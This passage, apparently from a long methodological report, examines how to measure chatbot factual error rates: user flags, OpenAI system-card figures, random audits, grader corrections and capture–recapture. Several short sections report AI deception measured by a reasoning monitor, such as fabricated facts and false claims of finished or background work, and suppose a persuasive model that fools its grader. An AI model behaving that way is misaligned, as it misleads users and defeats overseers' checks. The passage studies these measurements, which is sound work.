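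| Model | Reduction on high-stakes questions | Reduction on flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant, with web search | 26.8% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, without web search | 19.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 52.5% | 37.3% |

The reductions in the right-hand column are all smaller, which suggests that choosing old failures didn't greatly inflate the results. This isn't conclusive, because OpenAI may have worked hardest on medicine, law and finance, so the improvement there could have been larger anyway.

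### Errors that users missed and errors that weren't

A flagged set contains only conversations in which a user suspected an error. The grader checks each new answer in full, so it can catch false claims that the user would have missed. But if users rarely notice a model's errors on a subject, the set will include few conversations about that subject.

The earlier example with easy and hard errors shows how misleading this could be. Half of the chatbot's 50,000 false answers were easy to spot and half were hard, but 95 of the 100 correct flags concerned the easy half. Suppose a new model makes half as many easy errors and twice as many hard ones. Its total rises by 25%, from 50,000 to 62,500. On a flagged set made from the 100 correct flags, however, its errors would fall by about 42%, assuming that the old model would fail equally often on both kinds of question if asked again.

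The set also includes true answers that users wrongly flagged. These do little harm to the overall error rate, because they come from ordinary conversations that only make the set easier. They matter more when OpenAI measures repeated errors. If a user flagged the correct answer "ten" because they believed that the Danube flows through twelve countries, a new model that answered "ten" would appear to repeat an error, and one that answered "twelve" would appear to have fixed it. To prevent this, someone has to confirm each flagged error before the test. OpenAI doesn't mention such a check in its descriptions of the method.

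### What OpenAI leaves out

Outside researchers have criticised how little OpenAI discloses. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), a Fortune report, describes changes to Astra's launch announcement on September 3 and 4. Astra's score on an "internal hallucination benchmark" went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items.

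The benchmark with scores of 4.2% and 12.2% probably measures how often models misrepresent their own abilities, not how they perform on conversations users flagged. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists it among tests of alignment and describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" in which Astra made fewer misleading claims about its own abilities. OpenAI also says that Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent what it can do, which matches the gap between the two scores. The scores also don't measure the share of ChatGPT's answers that are false, though readers could easily take them that way.

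The criticism still applies to the flagged set. OpenAI describes the set in two paragraphs of the Astra system card, without saying there how many conversations it contains, what they are about, which models gave the original answers or how often the grader is wrong.

The number of conversations matters most for small differences. Suppose GPT-5.4 made an error in 50% of its responses. GPT-5.5's 3% improvement would bring that down to 48.5%, and OpenAI would need about 17,000 responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Having both models answer the same questions could reduce that number, though probably not to a few hundred. A company spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model and the run. A 3% reduction is at most three percentage points, so it could be noise. The 33% and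 37.3% reductions in false claims are much less likely to be noise.

OpenAI also doesn't say whether it keeps the flagged conversations out of training. A model trained on corrected answers to these questions would do well on the test without being more reliable elsewhere. The company guards against this more carefully in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. Half of the prompts in those tests come from an attacking program that OpenAI didn't use to create training data.

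Other developers, such as Google and Anthropic, could run the same kind of test because they store conversations along with users' feedback. Academics can't rerun OpenAI's test because the conversations are private, but they can build a rough substitute from public logs, much as Liu and colleagues did when they had a model rewrite 2,000 answers that had drawn complaints in WildChat and LMSYS. OpenAI could still publish the number of conversations in the set and the grader's accuracy, or let an outside auditor check a sample, without releasing anyone's chats. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that developers who revise a published score should also report what changed about the assessment.

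## Error rates found by checking ordinary answers

Conversations that users flag are unusually hard, so error rates on them don't show how often a chatbot is wrong in ordinary use. Estimating that requires checking answers to typical questions, whether or not anyone complained. OpenAI has done this for several models, and academic researchers have done it for older chatbots.

### ChatGPT in August 2025

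For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), researchers gave two new models and the two they replaced a set of prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. An automated grader with web access picked out the factual claims in each answer and marked minor and major errors. The models could search the web too, as they can by default in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the card, gives the results:

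| Model | Claims with a minor or major error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (older, fast) | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main (newer, fast) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 (older, reasons first) | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking (newer, reasons first) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The claim-level rate includes minor errors but the response-level rate doesn't, so the response-level rate looks surprisingly low. The figures for gpt-5-thinking imply an average of about 7.5 claims per answer, of which 0.34 were false. If all of those errors were in 4.8% of answers, nearly every claim in those answers would have to be false. Many other answers must therefore have contained only minor errors. If errors were independent, about 29% of gpt-5-thinking's answers would contain at least one error of some kind. The true share is probably lower because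 errors cluster, but OpenAI didn't publish it.

These prompts are much closer to ordinary use than those in most tests of factual accuracy. On SimpleQA, without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of questions wrongly. Tests of factual accuracy can also exaggerate progress. On two public sets of prompts, which ask for biographies of notable people and detailed answers to machine-written questions, gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer factual errors than o3. On the ChatGPT prompts, the share of its claims that were wrong was only 2.8 times lower than o3's.

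OpenAI doesn't say in the card how many prompts it used or whether they included requests with little factual content, such as requests for poems. If it kept only prompts that called for facts, the share of all ChatGPT answers with a major error would be lower than the table suggests.

The models also wrote new answers for the test, so the grader didn't check the ones users had received. OpenAI did check live answers for flattery. In a random sample from early trials with real users, flattery was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The flattery score had fallen by 64% on a fixed set of prompts, so that earlier result predicted the change in live traffic fairly well. OpenAI reports no similar check for false statements.

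### GPT-5.2, with and without web search

*Introducing GPT-5.2* (OpenAI, December 2025) gives newer error rates for answers to real ChatGPT queries. With web search, 6.1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers contained errors, compared with 8.8% of GPT-5.1 Thinking's. Without search, the rates were 12.0% and 12.7%. Web search therefore roughly halved GPT-5.2's error rate, and the improvement over GPT-5.1 was much larger with search than without it.

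Both models ran at their maximum reasoning effort, which is more than many users get, so people who choose a quicker setting could see more errors. GPT-5.2's maximum was higher than GPT-5.1's, which may explain some of its advantage.

In its announcement of GPT-5.2, OpenAI said that answers with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, reported that GPT-5.2 performed on par with its predecessors or slightly better on representative prompts. Different reasoning settings or different definitions of an error could explain the discrepancy. The system card's response-level rate counts only major errors, while the announcement doesn't specify how serious an error had to be.

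The system card also reports that GPT-5.2, when it could browse the web, had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five areas: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI used "hallucination rate" to mean the share of claims that are wrong. If the term means the same here, a rate below 1% is compatible with errors in 6.1% of answers. For example, an answer with eight claims, each with a 0.8% chance of being wrong, has about a 6% chance of containing an error. Reading "below 1%" as a share of answers would then greatly overstate the model's reliability.

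The hallucination sections of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 system cards contain results only for flagged conversations, so the cards give no newer error rates for ordinary prompts.

### Hand-labeled answers from 2023

Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) had people label chatbot answers from real conversations in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*. They started with LMSYS and kept only English conversations with exactly two questions and two answers. They then removed unsafe conversations and those with very short or very long questions.

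A program then grouped the remaining conversations by subject. The researchers dropped groups that mainly involved stories or code, because these are hard to judge objectively. They took 400 conversations from the other groups, in proportion to each group's size, choosing those closest to the group's centre. The sample therefore represents typical questions better than unusual ones.

The annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers, or 31.4%, but they used a broad definition:

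| Type of hallucination | Answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 157 | 19.6% |
| Doesn't fit the user's request | 85 | 10.6% |
| Contradicts itself or the conversation | 9 | 1.1% |

One answer in the second group described amphetamine when the user had asked how to make it. The answer didn't address the question, perhaps sensibly, but it wasn't false. Counting only answers that contradict known facts lowers the rate from 31.4% to about 20%.

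The broad rate was much higher for some subjects than for others, reaching 60% for questions about maths and numbers, 60% for dates and calendars, and 42% for AI models. Errors also clustered within conversations. Only 40.8% of conversations contained a hallucination, whereas about 53% would have if the two answers in each conversation had gone wrong independently.

The questions came from real users, but those users were volunteers on a site for comparing models. The answers came from 25 models available in 2023, so these rates are weak evidence about current chatbots. GPT-4o's 20.6% is close to the 19.6% here, but OpenAI's figure counted only major errors and came from a grader that used the web. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4o was more accurate than the 2023 models.

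### How the choice of grader changes the rate

People disagree about which answers are false. In the study by Ren and colleagues, three annotators independently labeled the first 200 conversations. Their agreement on whether an answer contained a hallucination was 0.59, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The lead annotator settled the disagreements, and one annotator labeled the other 200 conversations alone.

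To test its automated grader, OpenAI had people judge the claims that the grader had extracted, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. Researchers inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. The 75% is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't say how it chose the sample. If 12.9% of claims are false, as OpenAI measured for GPT-4o, a grader that called every claim true would be right 87% of the time. Either the grader and the people disagreed a great deal, or the sample had an unusually high share of doubtful claims. The comparison also misses errors in claims that the grader failed to extract.

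Ren and colleagues tested six language models as graders on their 800 answers. They published how many hallucinations each model found and how often its accusations were right, which is enough to calculate the error rate that each would have reported:

| Grader | Hallucinations it found | Accusations that were right | Error rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 62% | 14% |
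| Qwen-3-32B | 65% | 63% | 32% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 54% | 42% |
| Human annotators | – | – | 31.4% |

The same answers could therefore appear to have an error rate of 14% or 42%, depending on the grader. Qwen's total is almost exactly right, but only because its false positives happen to offset the hallucinations it missed. Majority voting among several models did no better than the best single model, probably because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

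These graders were fairly small and had no web access, so OpenAI's grader is probably much better. But its errors could still matter when the true rate is low. A grader that wrongly marks 2% of true claims as false would add little to GPT-4o's rate of 12.9%, but could account for nearly half of gpt-5-thinking's 4.5%.

### Missing names and missing conversations

Removing personal details from conversations can make true statements look invented, and OpenAI suspected that this happened in its GPT-5.5 tests. OpenAI also thought that the removal might affect GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differently, so even the increase between them was uncertain. The increase would still be right if the removal added the same number of false alarms for both models.

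Ren and colleagues avoided this by leaving out every conversation that contained redacted text, which probably also removed many questions about named people.

Other exclusions are harder to assess. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI randomly sampled conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve its models, excluding conversations with images or other media, and had the new model rewrite the final answer in each. The sample therefore leaves out people who refuse to share their data, who may ask different questions, perhaps about confidential work.

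OpenAI tested how realistic this method was by having GPT-5.5 rewrite its own answers. Because the same model wrote both the original and rewritten answers, their rates of bad behaviour should have matched. For misleading behaviour such as hiding uncertainty or claiming unfinished work was complete, the rates typically differed by a factor of 1.5. Comparing two models' rewritten answers removes some of this error, but the absolute rates remain rough.

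### Knowing fabrication and honest mistakes

OpenAI also publishes rates of "deception" in ChatGPT traffic, which readers could easily mistake for hallucination rates. Models such as o3 write out their reasoning before they answer. A *monitor*, a program that reads this reasoning, flags answers that misrepresent it or misstate what the model did. If a model concludes in its reasoning that the Danube flows through ten countries but answers twelve, the monitor should flag the answer. There is no mismatch to detect if the model makes the same error in its reasoning.

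In the GPT-5 tests, the monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's answers and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. On a separate set of labeled conversations, it flagged 84% of the deceptive ones, and 81% of its flags were correct. But in another sample of ChatGPT conversations, 22.0% of o3's answers contained a major factual error. If that sample was similar to the one the monitor checked, the monitor would have missed more than three-quarters of the o3 answers with major errors, even if every answer it flagged contained one.

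The two measures can also change by very different amounts. On live traffic from trials before GPT-5.2's release, OpenAI measured deception in 7.7% of GPT-5.1's answers and 1.6% of GPT-5.2's. In the same system card, it reported little or no improvement in factual accuracy. Deception in that test included invented facts and citations, but also false claims of working in the background.

In these tests, the rate also depended heavily on the choice of prompts. GPT-5.2 was deceptive 5.4% of the time on prompts similar to those that had previously led to deceptive answers, more than three times its rate on live traffic. It was deceptive 88.8% of the time when researchers removed the image from a question and demanded an answer in a strict format.

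OpenAI calls GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of fabricated facts "very low". That result comes from a program that reads the model's reasoning, and OpenAI says the program is less precise for this category than for others. The result is therefore weak evidence about how often GPT-5.6 Sol makes honest mistakes.

### How many errors there are for each complaint

No company appears to have published both an audited rate of false answers and a count of user flags for the same answers. The data on BlenderBot 3 come closest, because crowdworkers judged messages that users had also rated, but they judged them as good or bad rather than true or false.

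Between June 2024 and June 2025, ChatGPT users gave a thumbs-down to at least about one answer in 10,000. OpenAI's test in August 2025 found a major error in 20.6% of answers from GPT-4o, which was in use during that period. If that rate held for ChatGPT as a whole, there were roughly 2,100 answers with a major error for every thumbs-down.

This ratio could be much too high. The one-in-10,000 figure is a minimum, and OpenAI may have tested only prompts that called for facts. The table makes generous allowances for both:

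| Assumption | Answers with a major error per thumbs-down |
|---|---|
| Figures as published | 2,100 |
| Users really rate ten times as many answers | 210 |
| In addition, only a third of ChatGPT's answers are like those OpenAI tested | 70 |

These allowances cut the ratio by a factor of 30 but still leave 70 answers with a major error for each thumbs-down. Even if half of the errors that OpenAI's grader found weren't real, the ratio would be 35. So most false answers must have gone unnoticed or unreported, whatever the exact definitions.

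Counting only complaints about factual errors would widen the gap again. In WildFeedback's data, factual errors made up 18.55% of users' expressions of dissatisfaction. If the same share of thumbs-downs were about factual errors, the ratio would be about 380 with the generous allowances and about 11,000 without them. Including answers with only minor errors would raise both figures further.

The gap is far smaller for typed corrections. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that at most 14% of their sample of LMSYS conversations contained a message pointing out an error. Ren and colleagues found a hallucination in 40.8% of theirs, about three times the share. But the last answer in a conversation has no recorded reply, so in two-answer conversations only the first answer could have drawn a recorded correction. If first answers were wrong as often as answers in general, the fairer comparison is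 31% with 14%, or about two to one.

Definitions matter more here because the numbers are close. About a third of the hallucinations that Ren and colleagues counted were failures to do what the user asked. Users notice these easily, and many of the typed complaints were about similar failures. The samples also differ. Conversations in the earlier study could be longer, which gave users more chances to object. Many LMSYS users were there to compare models, and the models of 2023 made more obvious mistakes. The ratio for today's ChatGPT users could be much higher, even for typed corrections.

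## Estimating the true error rate from reports and random samples

The ratios of errors to complaints for ChatGPT are rough partly because the audits and the thumbs-downs cover different sets of answers. A company can get a much better figure by checking flagged and unflagged answers from the same period.

### Checking the flags and a sample of the rest

In the invented example, users filed 195 reports about a million answers, and fact-checkers confirmed that 100 of those answers were false. Suppose the fact-checkers then pick 2,000 of the other 999,805 answers at random and find that 100 of these are false too. Scaling up the sample and adding the confirmed flags gives the estimated number of false answers:

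$$100 + 999{,}805 \times \frac{100}{2{,}000} \approx 50{,}090$$

The error rate is therefore about 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 6% to account for sampling error. The recall of the flags is 100/50,090, or 0.2%. These estimates require a random sample and accurate fact-checkers, but no assumption about how many errors users notice or report.

Medical researchers use the same design. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, estimated how many of 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta had had a recurrence. Checked hospital reports confirmed 64 recurrences. Staff also read the medical records of a random sample of 200 patients. Of the 188 in the sample without a confirmed report, 19 had had a recurrence. Applying that rate to all 965 patients without a confirmed report gives about 97.5 missed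 recurrences and a total of 161.5, with a 95% interval of 130 to 204. The random sample alone gave an interval of 113 to 206, about a quarter wider.

The hospital reports narrowed the interval because they had found about 40% of the recurrences. Flags that find 0.2% of false answers barely narrow it. The company in the example would get the same 5% if it ignored the flags, and it needs to check them only to measure their precision and recall.

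Flags and other warning signs are more useful for finding rare errors. Suppose 100 out of a million answers contain a dangerous medical falsehood. A random sample of 2,000 answers has an 82% chance of containing none of them. But if a program can pick out 10,000 risky-looking answers that include 90 of the 100, checking a random 2,000 of those would turn up about 18.

The company then has to correct for having sampled some answers at a higher rate than others. An answer with a one-in-five chance of selection counts as five answers, and one with a one-in-a-thousand chance counts as a thousand. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) describes an equivalent method, which is to calculate the rate within each group and weight it by the group's share of the total.

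Pinterest, the image-sharing site, samples content every day to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons for not relying on user reports, including that some people don't report content they went looking for. A chatbot user who wants a conspiracy theory confirmed is similarly unlikely to flag an answer that confirms it. By sampling more heavily from posts that a program had scored as risky, Pinterest got 6 to 11 times as many violations in its sample for the same amount of checking. The estimated rates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

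Uneven sampling can make estimates of very rare errors jump from month to month. If the company also checked 1,000 of the 990,000 less risky answers and happened to find one of the ten dangerous ones there, that single answer would count as 990 in the estimate.

*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics*, a 2022 paper on disease monitoring, recommends drawing the random sample after voluntary testing has closed, so that the sampling doesn't influence who volunteers. Reading old chats wouldn't influence who flags answers, but a user may flag an answer weeks after receiving it, so the company needs a closing date for flags before it draws the sample.

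The main practical problem is labour. If a careful check takes 15 minutes, checking 2,000 answers takes 500 hours. The main ethical problem is that people who didn't flag anything haven't invited anyone to read their conversations. Pinterest can check a picture without knowing who looked at it, whereas a chat may include the user's name and diagnosis.

An audit could also miss some users because their chats are no longer stored when the sample is drawn. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company keeps Claude Code data for only 30 days when consumers don't let it use their data to improve its models, and it offers some businesses the option of having no data kept on its servers.

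### Correcting for an imperfect grader

An automated grader can check far more than 2,000 answers, but it makes mistakes. Two numbers describe them. *Sensitivity* (*Se*) is the share of false answers that the grader marks as false, and *specificity* (*Sp*) is the share of true answers that it leaves alone. If *e* is the real error rate, the share of answers that the grader marks as false, *m*, is

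$$m = Se \cdot e + (1 - Sp)(1 - e)$$

Solving for *e* gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen:

$$e = \frac{m + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Suppose the grader marks 8% of answers as false, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96%. The estimated true error rate is 0.04/0.76, or 5.3%. In 100,000 answers, the grader would catch about 4,200 of the 5,300 false ones and wrongly mark about 3,800 true ones as false, so nearly half of the answers it marked as false would be true.

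The result depends heavily on specificity. If specificity were 95% instead of 96%, the estimate would drop to 4.0%, and at 97% it would rise to 6.5%. Sensitivity would have to change by more than ten percentage points to have a similar effect. At a specificity of 91%, the formula gives an error rate of −1.4%, which is impossible. In *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) criticize the formula because it often produces negative estimates and because researchers who use it treat sensitivity and specificity as known when they are only estimates. The formula is also undefined when a grader is equally likely to mark true and false answers as errors, because the denominator is then zero, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains.

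To estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity, people have to check some of the answers it graded. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides an interval that includes the uncertainty from this step. It also shows when the correction is more precise than using the human checks alone, which is not always the case.

In this example, adding the grader's verdicts doesn't make the estimate more precise, because the grader is too inaccurate and false answers are too rare. If people check 1,000 random answers, their results alone give the error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. If the company uses those 1,000 checks to correct the grader's verdicts on an unlimited number of other answers, the margin is about 1.7 points.

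*Prediction-powered inference*, a method that *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) credits to Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023, combines the two sources differently. It starts from the human result and uses the grader only to adjust for luck in the sample. A later version of the method multiplies the adjustment by a factor λ, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible:

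$$e \approx e_{\text{human}} + \lambda\,(m_{\text{all}} - m_{\text{sample}})$$

Suppose people find that 5.0% of the 1,000 answers are false. The grader marks 7.5% of those answers as false, compared with 8.0% of all answers, so the sample was probably slightly easier than average. With λ = 0.5, the estimate becomes 5.25%. The margin is about 1.1 points, which is smaller than with either the human checks alone or the Rogan–Gladen correction. People alone would have to check about 1,640 answers to match that precision.

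A grader's accuracy measured on one chatbot may not hold for another. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen formula stays unbiased when the share of true answers changes, but only if the grader's accuracy stays the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this accuracy can vary a great deal between models. On a scale where 0 means useless and 1 means perfect (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), one grader scored 0.09 on one model's answers to a set of biology questions and 0.38 on another's. A company that uses the same correction for two models can therefore conclude that the wrong one is more accurate, with an interval that makes the conclusion look certain.

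A persuasive chatbot could cause this problem. Suppose a new version gives false answers 6% of the time instead of 5.3%, but the grader catches only 60% of them instead of 80%. The grader would mark 7.4% of the new answers as false. Correcting that figure with the old sensitivity gives an estimated error rate of 4.4%, so the new version would look better even though it is worse. The company therefore needs fresh human checks for every version it compares.

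*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study of scientific peer review, applied the correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. With those values, the formula cuts a raw rate of 5% to about 2% but leaves a raw rate of 20% almost unchanged. Pinterest normally publishes uncorrected rates on its internal dashboards, but applies the correction when the share of harmless content that its grader wrongly flags reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the chatbot example that share is half of the measured rate, about five times Pinterest's threshold, so the chatbot company would need the correction.

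### Comparing two lists of errors

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake without catching them all. They catch and tag 100 fish, put them back, and later catch 200. If 20 of the 200 have tags, the tagged fish are probably about a tenth of the population, so the lake has about 1,000 fish. This method is called *capture–recapture*, and people have also used it to estimate the number of faults in a large piece of software, according to *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018). In software inspection, the two "catches" are the faults that two inspectors find separately, and the estimate comes from how many both found.

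A company could try this with false answers. Suppose users correctly flag 100, a checking program searches the logs and finds 2,000 that people confirm, and 20 are on both lists. The estimate is

$$\frac{100 \times 2{,}000}{20} = 10{,}000$$

The true number of errors in the example is 50,000. The method assumes that an error on one list is no more likely than any other error to be on the other list. If that were true, the program, which found 4% of all errors, would have found four of the 100 errors that users reported, but it found 20.

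The overlap is too large because the users and the program both catch the easy errors. Suppose 10,000 of the false answers are easy to spot, and neither the users nor the program ever catches any of the other 40,000. Capture–recapture would then correctly count the easy ones and miss the rest.

Disease researchers are familiar with this problem. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* points out that lists overlap more when some cases are more likely to be caught than others. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* warns that the resulting estimates are too low, and recommends using at least three lists so that researchers can check for dependence between them. A chatbot company may have trouble finding a third list, because thumbs-downs and typed corrections both come from users who noticed the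 error and so are hardly separate sources.

*Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* describes how researchers chose a method that estimates a minimum number of whooping cough cases, because they expected doctors to miss milder ones at several stages, from testing to reporting. A chatbot company could likewise treat its estimate of 10,000 errors as a minimum, which would be much more informative than the 100 confirmed flags. But the true number could still be lower. If users mostly caught errors about their own lives and the program mostly caught errors about history, few errors would appear on both lists and the estimate could be far too high. With only two errors on both lists, it would be 100,000.

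Using a random sample as the second list solves the independence problem but leaves little reason to use capture–recapture. In the cancer study, capture–recapture with a random sample gave an interval of 120 to 263 recurrences, nearly twice as wide as the interval from the combined design. For the chatbot, a random sample of 2,000 answers would probably contain no flagged answers, so the two lists would have no overlap from which to estimate the total.

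The method takes little work if both lists already exist, but the company has to know exactly which answer each flag refers to. It also has to let a program search everyone's chats for errors, and some users may object to this even if no person reads most of the chats.

### Asking users at random or after the outcome

A company can choose which users to ask for feedback instead of depending on volunteers. In Claude Code, Anthropic shows some users the question "How is Claude doing this session?", and a setting controls the probability that it appears. Anthropic stores only the rating unless the user separately agrees to share the transcript. Anthropic calls the survey a simple measure of satisfaction, so it doesn't estimate how often Claude Code says something false.

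The company in the invented example would learn more by asking a more specific question. Suppose it asks 10,000 randomly chosen users whether anything in the last answer was wrong, and they all reply honestly. About 195 would say yes, which is equivalent to 19,500 per million answers. Users sent 390 reports of any kind about the million answers in the example, so the reporting rate is 2%, which the company could not have calculated from its logs alone.

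Estimating the noticing rate also requires fact-checking. If the company checked 2,000 of the 10,000 answers, it would find about 100 false ones, and users would have noticed about 20 of those. That gives an estimated noticing rate of 20%, although with so few errors the true rate could easily be anywhere from 12% to 28%.

In practice, many users would dismiss the question, and those who had just spotted a mistake might be more willing to answer. The question could also make people look harder, much as a warning raised the number of dislikes in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues. The measured noticing rate would then be higher than the rate among users who aren't asked. People also get tired of pop-ups, so a company can't ask often.

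Asking users later catches delayed errors, which they could not have recognised at first. For example, a chatbot could ask a traveller a week after giving visa advice whether the advice turned out to be right. In the earlier invented split between self-revealing, delayed and silent errors, follow-up questions could raise the share that users are able to report from 10% to 30%.

No company appears to have published results from this kind of follow-up for a chatbot. Medicine offers a model. In the Atlanta study, researchers drew a sample in 2022 to check diagnoses that patients first received between 2013 and 2015. But hospitals keep records for years, while a chatbot company may have promised to delete conversations within weeks. A follow-up can also expose a secret, for instance if a question about last month's pregnancy advice appears on a shared family tablet. Users should therefore have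 to opt in, which brings back some of the bias towards volunteers.

### Paying experts to recheck their own chats

A nurse who asked a chatbot about dosages may have been too busy to check the answers at the time. A researcher could pay her to check a random sample of them against reference books. Unlike an outside fact-checker, she knows the subject and remembers what she needed.

Researchers can do this without the company's help. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 users downloaded and donated their ChatGPT histories, which contained 138,231 conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) explains that Article 15(3) of the EU's data protection law gives Europeans a right to such a copy. The download lists the answers the user has rated, so a researcher could compare the errors an expert finds in a user's conversations with the ones that user flagged at the time. Both papers collected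 their data to study other questions.

Even this large collection would probably contain few flags. If each conversation had five answers and users pressed thumbs-down once in 10,000 answers, the 300 histories would contain about 70 flags. That would be enough to confirm that recall is low, but not to compare subjects.

Experts are expensive, and their judgments can differ or be wrong. *ExpertQA* (2023) asked specialists for questions from their work and had the claims in the answers judged. It reports that people from rarer fields were hard to find and that checking every small claim separately would cost significantly more. *DeepFact* (2026) tested experts with PhD-level training by hiding claims with known answers, some deliberately falsified, among those they were reviewing. It concluded that experts working without help were unreliable on this kind of material.

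Consent from an expert does not cover other people whose details may appear in the expert's old chats, such as a nurse's patients or a lawyer's clients. Experts would have to withhold these conversations, and the remaining ones might be easier than average.

### Planting known errors

The noticing rate is easiest to measure when the researcher already knows which answers are false. A company could recruit testers, tell them that some answers will contain deliberate errors, and count how many errors they catch. Trials with doctors have used the same idea, showing them deliberately wrong suggestions next to X-rays.

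Measuring the full recall of flags in this way would require planting a very large number of errors. If testers behaved like the users in the invented example and flagged 0.2% of false answers, the company would have to plant 50,000 errors to collect 100 flags. Planting 1,000 errors and asking testers afterwards which answers they doubted would be far more practical. If they doubted 20%, the result would be accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points. The company would still need to ask ordinary users questions at random to estimate the reporting rate.

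Choosing realistic errors is the harder problem. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people recognised glaring inventions almost twice as often as subtle ones, so a careless choice of errors could nearly double the measured noticing rate. *DeepFact* dealt with this by studying how real models fail and then copying those kinds of mistake. But if a company learns about real failures from user flags, it will copy the errors that users already notice.

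Testers who expect errors will look harder than ordinary users, so the measured detection rate is likely to be too high. Planting errors in ordinary users' answers without telling them would remove that problem, but it would deceive people who rely on the answers. Even with consent, a company should correct every false answer before a tester repeats it to somebody else, and should avoid planting errors about medicine, law or money. The test would therefore leave out many of the subjects where an unnoticed error does the most harm.

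### What a company would have to publish

Some technology companies already publish rates from random samples. Google's *Transparency Report* gives the percentage of YouTube views that go to videos breaking the site's rules, which the company estimates from a sample of views checked by reviewers. Meta (2022) describes the scope of an assessment of how it collects, processes and reports similar figures. Pinterest, however, keeps its absolute rates for sensitive subjects confidential.

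Benenson (2026) complained in *Introducing* that Anthropic never publishes the combined results of its Claude Code survey, and set up an independent survey, Code Canary, to collect ratings.

A single rate isn't enough either. In *Meaningful Platform Transparency*, the Integrity Institute asks how the public should judge whether 0.02% is good or bad. It argues that people want to know how many users were affected and why. For outsiders to make sense of a chatbot's complaint counts, its developer would have to publish:

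- how many answers the chatbot gave in the period, to how many users, and how many of those users could send feedback at all;
- the number of flags under each reason, the wording of the menu, and the date of any change to it;
- the share of flags for inaccuracy that were correct, and how the checkers decided;
- the error rate in a random sample of ordinary answers from the same period, per claim and per answer, with an interval and a description of the conversations left out;
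- the sensitivity and specificity of any automated grader, measured separately for each model.

OpenAI's figure of 75% agreement between its grader and people doesn't meet the last requirement, because it doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms. The direction of a grader's mistakes is one of the main questions in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, a 2026 paper on automated graders, which notes that answering it requires human-checked labels.

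In the earlier invented example of a more persuasive new version, these items would give this comparison:

| Per million answers | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of false answers | 195 | 154 |
| Reports that were correct | 51% | 39% |
| Error rate in a random sample | 5% | 6% |
| Recall of reports | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The company would need to check about 8,100 randomly sampled answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 6%. With 2,000 from each, it would usually miss the difference.
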